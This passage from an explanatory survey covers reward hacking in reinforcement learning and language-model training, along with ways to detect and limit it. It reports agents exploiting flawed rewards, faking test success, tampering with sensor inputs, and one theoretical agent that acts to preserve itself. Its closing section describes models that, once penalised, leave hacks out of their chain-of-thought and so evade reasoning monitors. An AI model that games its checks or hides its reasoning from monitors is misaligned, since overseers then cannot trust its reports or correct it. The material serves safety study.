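A learned reward can also fail because its inputs lack a necessary feature. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) trained reward models for a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. When the reward model's inputs included the food, agents trained on it succeeded in 97% of attempts. When the inputs omitted the food, agents brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4%. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this feature.

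### What merely goes along with success

In their main experiments, Tien and colleagues gave the reward models all the information needed to determine the true reward. They generated 52,326 comparisons from that reward, fitted a reward model to them and trained agents with it.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
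| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot did better in the test with and without food, so the results evidently depend on the set-up. On the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failing agents an average of 45.0 and the successful ones 3.4, so the training algorithm was not at fault.

The failing agents on that task folded the robot's arm and spun it. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the comparison data, so the model learned a small positive weight for speed. Suppose it awards 1 point for reaching the target and 0.01 points per unit of speed. If no speed in the data exceeds 5, speed adds at most 0.05 points and hardly affects the model's accuracy. But an arm spinning at 500 earns 5 points from speed alone. Spinning also takes the agent far outside the data, so this is distribution shift with an identifiable cause.

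The feeding robot's reward failed because most examples approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute one. Both distances are 10 centimetres when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, and both are 0 at the mouth. When the spoon is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the absolute distance is 10 centimetres again but the signed distance is −10, which the model scored as better than feeding the person. The agents therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

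Agents did much better on the reaching task when the researchers removed irrelevant inputs, and improved further as more were removed. Removing inputs could not fix the feeding task, because distance to the mouth is relevant and the model used it wrongly. On the scratching task, more data, larger networks and fewer irrelevant inputs all failed. Success rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement. The network already had the information to calculate this but had not learned to, which supports having people teach such features directly, as Bobu and colleagues did.

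These reward models learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Someone who kept comparing clips during training, as in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, would probably have noticed a spinning arm and rated that clip lower.

### Length, confidence and agreement in text

Longer answers are often more complete and confident ones are often right, so a reward model for text can predict people's choices fairly well from length and tone. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) measured how much five reward models, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark, relied on such features.

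A test for length bias used school mathematics problems, where padding doesn't make an answer more correct. Each model had to choose between a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either about 171 words long or padded to about 477. An older model performed at chance when the correct answer was short but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

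All five reward models penalized expressions of uncertainty. Opening a correct answer with one reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average, and every model scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was stated with hesitation. An agent trained on such a reward model has an incentive to sound certain whether or not it is.

To test for bias toward agreeing with the user, the researchers took questions that a model judged correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. This bias was also the hardest to remove. Deleting a single direction from a model's internal activations reduced the effects of length, hedging and answer order, but deleting the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to favor users' correct answers. Agreement with the user is partly informative, and no simple correction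 separates the informative part from the bias.

Formatting can also bias a reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that can cause such bias.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily help. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers by following Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and the researchers fitted a reward model to its choices, with a separate weight for each kind of behaviour. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement, yet the fitted weight on it was positive. The researchers could at least read the weight and constrain its sign, which is not possible with an ordinary reward network.

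Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on one of the five reward models from the earlier study, minus a penalty for length:

reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

Raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither. Dropping a hedge saves tokens and also earns a higher score from a reward model that gives lower scores to expressions of doubt, which probably explains the shift. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who tested only that would have considered the penalty a success.

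Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot in general show whether a bias is gone or has moved elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The tester also has to train a policy and measure its other behaviors. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out that the bias had moved.

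### Failures that look like successes

If a success and a failure produce the same inputs, any reward function that uses only those inputs must give them the same reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an example from an experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera. On screen it appeared to be holding the object, so people approved.

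As an observation map, the camera merged two states that a bisimulation would keep apart, because only one deserved the reward. More comparisons from the same camera could not have corrected this, since the raters lacked the same information as the reward model. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

Visual judges can also confuse states that a person could easily tell apart. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robots on learned visual rewards and looked for attempts that performed the right action on the wrong object, such as opening the top drawer instead of the middle one. Both successes and these failures became more common during training, and the same happened on a physical robot.

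A developer might miss this problem. Suppose that in 100 early attempts the robot opens the correct middle drawer 20 times, another drawer 5 times and no drawer 75 times. A judge that can't tell the drawers apart but is otherwise perfect gets 95 attempts right. If training on its scores triples both kinds of opening, the robot succeeds 60 times out of 100 and opens the wrong drawer 15 times. The usual checks would not reveal the problem, because the judge was 95% accurate and the robot's success rate tripled.

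The errors can be much cruder. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* studied agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* that were supposed to fetch a key and leave the room. It found that a learned vision-language reward model rewarded them in large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs.

Another common way to build a visual reward is to measure distance in a learned feature space. An encoder turns the current image into features z and an image of the goal into features z_g. In *Wish you were here* (2021), which trained simulated robot hands, the agent earned

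r = 1 if ‖z − z_g‖ < ε, and 0 otherwise.

The reward then depends on which details the encoder keeps. If it leaves out a small object, images that differ only in that object are at distance zero, and the agent can earn the reward without touching the object. Encoders trained to reconstruct images are prone to this. The reward also depends on the threshold ε. If images of a held object and of one lying beside the gripper are 0.1 apart in feature space, any ε above 0.1 rewards both.

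*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) compared such distances on a task in which an agent had to find a particular object in a 3D game world. Agents succeeded 33.0% of the time when rewarded for a small distance between raw images, and 44.0% of the time when the distance was between reconstruction features. Success rose to 77.8% when the reward came from a network trained to recognise success, which received five example images for each new goal. These results suggest that similar features are a weak substitute for a measure of success, but they do not prove that the agents were exploiting false matches, because a distance can also be a poor guide without being exploitable.

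### Curiosity and random noise

Some rewards come from the agent's own predictions. A curiosity reward pays the agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict, in the hope that it will explore. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²,

where φ(x′) is the features of the next observation and f is a network that predicts them from the current observation x and the action a. The network keeps learning, so familiar places become predictable and stop paying. With this reward alone, and one of the methods for learning φ, agents scored higher than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games.

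The weakness of rewarding prediction error is that some things never become predictable. Suppose the error in a new corridor starts at 4 and halves with each visit, so the agent earns at most 8 in total. A television showing random noise, with an average error of 1, earns it an average of 1 per step for as long as it watches. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with experience, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness and does not. Prediction error includes both. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes watching the television as reward hacking because the agent collects a bonus meant for discoveries without discovering anything.

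Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward only at the far end, and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Without the television, curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. With it, they learned far more slowly, though some reached the goal reliably after long training. The researchers had not noticed this problem in ordinary games, so its severity depends on how much randomness the environment contains.

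Better features solve only part of the problem. Features trained with an inverse dynamics loss leave out a television that plays by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that these features include the television once the agent has a remote control, because the agent's actions then affect the screen.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed prediction-error curiosity in 1991, suggested a different remedy the same year, which was to reward the agent for reducing its error rather than for the error itself. The agent should then get no reward from noise on average. But measuring the error once before and once after an update gives a noisy estimate of the reduction. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested both rewards in a world with some random cells and measured how well the agent's world model predicted the environment. Rewarding raw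 prediction error failed completely. Rewarding the one-step reduction left a higher final error (2.94) than exploring at random (2.35).

### Inputs that the agent can change

An agent can exploit a mistake in a reward function even when all its inputs are accurate. *OVRL-V2* (2023) reports an example in simulated navigation. An earlier reward function rewarded agents for turning towards the goal, but only within a certain distance of it. Trained agents entered this area facing away, collected reward by turning round, left, turned away from the goal without penalty and entered again. The position and angle were correct, but the agents could exploit the reward because, as in the shaped corridor, the turning bonus was not potential-based.

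An agent can also corrupt the data its reward function receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this input tampering, and defines it as changing the relationship between that data and the facts that matter to the task, beyond the range the designer intended. A robot that tapes a picture over its camera lens is tampering with its input, but one that turns its head is not, because that change in view is within the intended range. The paper distinguishes input tampering from tampering with the reward function itself, for example by rewriting its code or influencing the feedback that trains it.

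In their example, an agent in a grid world should push diamonds into a goal area. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear there in the agent's view, which covers four cells. One cell of the grid adds a fake diamond to the view each time the agent visits it. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

The designer's choice of sensors affects the agent's incentive to cover the camera that the reward function uses. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering it also blinds the agent, which may then be unable to navigate. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover it and still see.

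*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers the extreme case, in which the agent controls what it observes. A device called the delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. When the environment produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o), where d is a program the agent writes. A reinforcement-learning agent's reward is part of its observation, so the agent can set the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

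The agent may not be certain that it has such a box. Let p be the probability it assigns to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), because without a box the reward still can't exceed 1. Using it is therefore better once

p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 per step from the real task will use the box by the time it is 67% sure, and an agent that earns 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure, so doing well at the real task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

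Ring and Orseau argue that other objectives have the same problem. An agent with a fixed goal forges observations that satisfy the goal, and an agent designed to predict its inputs makes them trivially predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can modify the agent's code. Under simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves as if its only aim were to survive, because it must stay intact to keep the box running. The analysis assumes agents with unlimited computing power, and several of the results are argued informally rather than fully proved.

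The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that the reward should depend on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that tapes a diamond to its lens knows it did so, so its model contains no extra diamond. Everitt and colleagues show that this can remove the incentive to tamper with inputs if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no incentive to distort its own model. The model also has to be accurate, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, it might shoot itself while drying its hair because it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

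Researchers have seen trained agents exploit mistaken reward functions many times. The evidence for tampering with inputs is thinner.

| Case | What is wrong | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation agent keeps re-entering the goal area | The formula | Trained agents |
| Robot hand blocks the view of the object | The image misleads people | Trained agent |
| Program exits with a success code before the tests run | The test result is false | Trained language model, in tasks with known loopholes |
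| Agent fills its view with fake diamonds | The image is false | Constructed example |
| Self-driving car uses a GPS fault to appear to have arrived | The sensor reading is false | Hypothetical case |
| Delusion box | The agent writes all its inputs | Theory |

The false grasp is close to the boundary. The camera worked normally, but the robot had learned to position itself where the picture was misleading. In the 2021 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents at the time mostly could not tamper seriously.

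That judgement now looks dated for coding agents. In the Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, the model learned to use tricks such as the false success code, though in tasks chosen for their loopholes. Coding agents also have more opportunity for such tricks than a robot in a simulator, because their programs often run on the same machine as the tests that grade them.

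## How can reward hacking be detected and limited?

Designers cannot foresee every flaw in a reward function or its inputs, but they can limit how far training pushes an agent to exploit those flaws and check whether a trained agent earns its reward by doing the task.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The usual safeguard in chatbot training is to penalise the policy for moving away from the one it started as. A reward model tends to be most accurate on ordinary answers, and the starting policy mostly writes ordinary answers. Training then maximises

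E[U(π)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀).

U is the proxy reward, π₀ is the starting policy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's probability under π₀ by e^(U/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a model gives a normal answer 99% of the time and a trick answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 4. With a penalty weight of λ = 3, the trick rises to 2.7% of answers. At λ = 1 it rises to 17%, and at λ = 0.5 to 80%. An equally rare answer that deserved its score of 4 would increase by the same amount, so the penalty limits improvements as well as tricks.

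Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. They take the answers with a reward above a high threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t. Those answers then contribute at least c to the average reward, because c/t × t = c. The KL divergence this requires depends on how rare the answers were at the start. The table compares a heavy tail with a light one for c = 10.

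| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence if it was 1/t² | KL divergence if it was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can gain 10 points of proxy reward while staying almost identical to the starting policy. Its answers are then no better than before, and a larger c would make the proxy gain arbitrarily large. With the light tail, the policy always has to move substantially away from the starting policy to get the same gain.

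The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light tails. When the Starling reward model scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chatbot, the scores roughly followed a normal distribution. The researchers then searched for word sequences with extreme rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the average reward. Future reward models could have heavier tails, but a designer can rule out this particular failure by capping the reward.

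A second theorem shows that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption. For example, a reward model that overrates padded answers violates it, because padding also makes answers worse. Keeping the KL divergence small does not guarantee against reward hacking in practice either, as *Better Call Reward* found with its legal model.

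### Limiting changes in the states visited

In a task with many steps, small changes in the agent's actions can add up. Suppose a trusted policy turns a dial up or down by one notch with equal probability, and a trained policy turns it up 55% of the time. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.005 per step. After 1,000 steps, the trusted policy has typically left the dial about 32 notches above or below where it began, while the trained policy has raised it by 100 on average.

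*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the same problem in a simulator of patients with diabetes, where the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the trusted policy's, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

Their remedy is to penalise changes in how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. If μ and μ₀ are these frequencies under the trained and the trusted policy, the penalty uses the chi-squared divergence,

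χ² = E[μ/μ₀ − 1],

averaged over the trained policy's visits. It punishes unfamiliar behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. A visit to a state that the trained policy reaches 1,000 times as often as the trusted one adds about 1,000 to the average inside χ², but only log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the average inside the KL divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the trusted policy's visits, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward over the same visits. Then

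true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the agent needs χ² = 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. The researchers also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide such a bound.

They tested the penalties on tasks where the proxy was known to be misleading. In one task, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic on a motorway. The true reward depends on commuting times, but the proxy is average speed. Agents trained on the proxy alone blocked the slip roads, so cars already on the motorway moved freely while those behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

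| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

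Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the penalty on visits also allowed more improvement. But on the pandemic task, where the agent decides how strict a lockdown should be, training with even the better penalty achieved only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved. The agent had to stay near a mediocre policy, so it couldn't move far towards a much better one.

The results in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty weight for each method. A designer who lacks the true reward would have to estimate the weight. Penalties on visits worked over a wider range of weights, so a poor estimate does less harm. They are harder to implement, because nobody can calculate the visit frequencies directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train an extra network to distinguish the two policies' visits and derive the penalty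 from its output.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent, because its actions do not affect which prompt it gets. The distinction matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained to do the same job. How much their scores disagree indicates how reliable the scores are, which a single model's score can't show. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table uses λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in the paper for selecting among finished answers.

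| Scores for an answer | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The first answer ranks above the second by the mean, but below it by the minimum or the variance penalty, because one of its three scores is low. This caution prevents reward hacking if the two high scores were errors, but it rejects a good answer if the low score was the error. The third row is harder to handle because all three models give the same inflated score to an answer whose true reward is 1, so no way of combining their scores reveals the mistake.

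Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five reward models, and flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. They selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. They found no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalised variance between its scores, but they did find it when they used the mean score and the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 75% compared with a single reward model.

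Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The ensembles reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse. So an ensemble is useful partly because it lets developers weaken the KL penalty.

The five models in each ensemble had the same pretraining and comparisons. They differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether this is enough variety. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the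 best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles with varied pretraining worked better than ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning. Both beat single models. Even the more varied ensembles failed when all the comparisons they were trained on were biased in the same direction. Agents trained to write factual summaries made them too short, agents trained on general summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused a few stock formats. The five reward models in *One Bias After Another* all gave lower scores to expressions of uncertainty, so an ensemble of them would too.

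Scores from different reward models can't always be combined directly. Human comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so two models can match on every difference and still use different zero points. If one model scores a pair of answers 7 and 5 and the other scores them 2 and 0, taking the minimum always selects the second model's score, and the first model has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. They also found that the minimum performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, but Coste and colleagues had good results with it.

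Pretraining several language models takes a lot of computation, so later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one shared network and reports about the same gold reward as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other versions, including some that add small trainable modules to a shared model and some that average the parameters of several reward models. These methods save computation by sharing more of the network, so they do not address errors that come from shared pretraining.

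### New labels during training

Developers can also keep asking people about the agent's latest behaviour and refit the reward model to their answers. This prevented persistent reward hacking in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, but it requires people to be available throughout training.

A deeper objection is that the agent's current behaviour affects which reward function it will have later. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and is bound by the first answer. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the mother always recommends banking and the father medicine, the child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask.

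Suppose asking the mother also costs 1 point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because doing so can earn 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father can earn only 1. Yet asking the father would have been better under both reward functions, since it leads to the same career rewards without the cost.

The researchers trained agents on a gridworld version, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. They treated the mother's view as correct.

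| What the parents say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it optimises | Reward under the mother's view | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

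In the second row, the agent has learned that either parent would answer "doctor". As long as it does not ask, it gives the two reward functions equal weight, so the money is still worth 5 (half of 10). The agent therefore avoids asking, even though the answer would correct it.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward function it learns on average. The process in the third row is not riggable, because either parent recommends each career half the time. But the agent still prefers to ask the father, who is closer, and follows the wrong advice whenever the parents disagree. In a more extreme example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black in chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. If the agent can swap the two reward functions before the toss, each remains equally likely, so the process is still not riggable.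 But after the swap, the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

A stricter condition rules out both problems by requiring the reward function to depend only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot alter. One way to meet it is to use the reward people would have specified if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the gridworld, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother. The counterfactual agents in the last column learned what she would say and acted on it, without always having to ask.

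Outside a gridworld, somebody would have to define such a default and predict what people would have wanted under it. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so fully preventing rigging conflicts with the freedom to correct mistakes.

The risk may be smaller in current preference-based training than in these examples. Armstrong's agents optimise the reward function they will eventually learn. Systems like the one by Christiano and colleagues instead train the policy at each step on the current reward model, so the agent gets no direct reward for steering future labels. It can still learn behaviour that happens to mislead the raters, as the robot hand did when it blocked the camera's view.

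### Treating the written reward as evidence

People usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, and remain uncertain about what the designer wants in other situations.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If the true reward is w·f, a weighted sum of features, the probability that the designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

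e^(β w·f̃).

Here f̃ gives the average feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how reliably the designer chooses well. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to compute a probability for each possible w. One approximation treats the agent's behaviour in the training environment as β expert demonstrations and applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

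In the researchers' main example, a robot has to reach a target over dirt and grass, and its designer never considers lava. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The training map contains no lava, so the lava feature totals 0 whatever the robot does, and every possible weight on lava is equally consistent with the written reward. On a new map, the direct route takes five steps, one of them across lava, and a detour takes nine.

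| Value of stepping on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 11 |
| 0, as in the written reward | 15 | 11 |
| +10 | 25 | 11 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava. A robot that maximises the average reward also crosses it if the three values are equally likely, because the direct route then averages 15. Uncertainty about the reward changes the robot's behaviour only if the robot also plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route whose lowest possible reward is highest, which is the detour.

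In their simulations, this approach reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. It also helped when the robot received only 50 raw measurements per cell and the designer had fitted the reward to samples of the known terrains. Results were worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

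The method also helps when features are only correlated with success. In another test, two sensors identified the terrain equally well during training, but on the new map one sensor classified some lava cells as the target and the other classified them as grass. The training map could not show which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

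The main drawback is that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises. The robot in the example would still have taken the detour if the unfamiliar terrain had been gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer in such cases. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards are only meaningful relative to each other. The choice of reference point affected their results considerably.

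The agent can be cautious only about things that were missing or ambiguous in training. If the training map had contained lava on the best route and the designer had not penalised it, the agent would infer that crossing lava is acceptable. The method also assumes a linear reward and requires repeated planning during inference, which is slow in complex environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by letting designers write a separate reward for each training environment, rather than one that works in all of them, and treating these rewards as evidence about a single underlying reward.

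### Measurements kept out of training

A designer can detect reward hacking more easily by keeping at least one measure of success out of both the training and the reward search. If the proxy reward keeps rising while this measure stalls or falls, something is probably wrong. Such a measure could have revealed that the robot arm in the BIRD study was pressing too hard on a patient.

The second measure should have different weaknesses from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a study in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate sets of comparisons, then trained a policy with one and monitored its score on the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because the two models shared their pretraining data, the gap may have understated the reward hacking. In their own tests, Eisenstein and colleagues used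 a larger reward model as the evaluator. It had learned from the same comparisons, so they added a separate language model that had not. They showed this model each pair of answers in both orders, since its choice could depend on which came first.

A held-out check becomes less informative each time a designer acts on its result. Suppose a check catches 90% of agents that hack their reward, and a faulty search produces only such agents. A designer who runs the search once has a 10% chance of accepting a bad agent. One who repeats it up to 20 times until an agent passes has an 88% chance, because 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. The check has then become part of the search, so the designer needs a different check for the final test.

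Another check is to compare the proxy with the true reward on the trained agent's behaviour. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the two were correlated on the steps the trusted policy took, but the correlation broke down after the agent trained on the proxy. A designer who can judge a sample of the agent's steps by hand can look for the same breakdown. Fixed rules for detecting such gaps need a valid measure of success, since a detector that counts missing success data as zero raises false alarms.

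People can also watch the agent, but their chance of seeing reward hacking depends heavily on which episodes they review. Suppose ten of 10,000 episodes contain reward hacking. Someone who reviews 50 random episodes has about a 5% chance of seeing one of the ten. If the hacks earn more reward than every honest attempt, all ten are among the 50 highest-scoring episodes. Reviewing the highest-scoring episodes is a sensible default because training favours a hack precisely when it earns more reward.

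Reviewers still miss whatever the recording does not show. Anthropic's study of cheating also found that good behaviour in one kind of task does not guarantee good behaviour in another.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal a hack that is hard to recognise from the actions alone. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises OpenAI research from March 2025 on cases in which an agent ended its tests early so that it appeared to pass. A monitor given only the agent's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one also given the reasoning caught 95%.

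However, the reasoning is an incomplete record. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment that Naru News also describes, researchers included hints about the answers in questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

OpenAI tried penalising another model whenever its reasoning mentioned a hack. The model hacked less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the hacks. The penalty depends on the text of the reasoning, so a model can avoid it either by not hacking or by hacking without mentioning it.

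Google observed a similar effect by accident in a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

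If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, these figures mean that 100 hacks at the start correspond to 126 at the end. The reasoning mentions about 89 of the hacks at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it leaves out rises from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would wrongly conclude that the model was hacking slightly less.

Developers can avoid this by using the reasoning only for monitoring. Even then, training on the final results might teach a model to keep incriminating text out of its reasoning, if it can. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what appeared in their reasoning. Cheng points out an exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored higher on OpenAI's test of this ability than any model current in October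 2026. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro before the test existed.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Models that are better at predicting text can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Both measures are imperfect guides to how well a monitor will work, but the paper concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.
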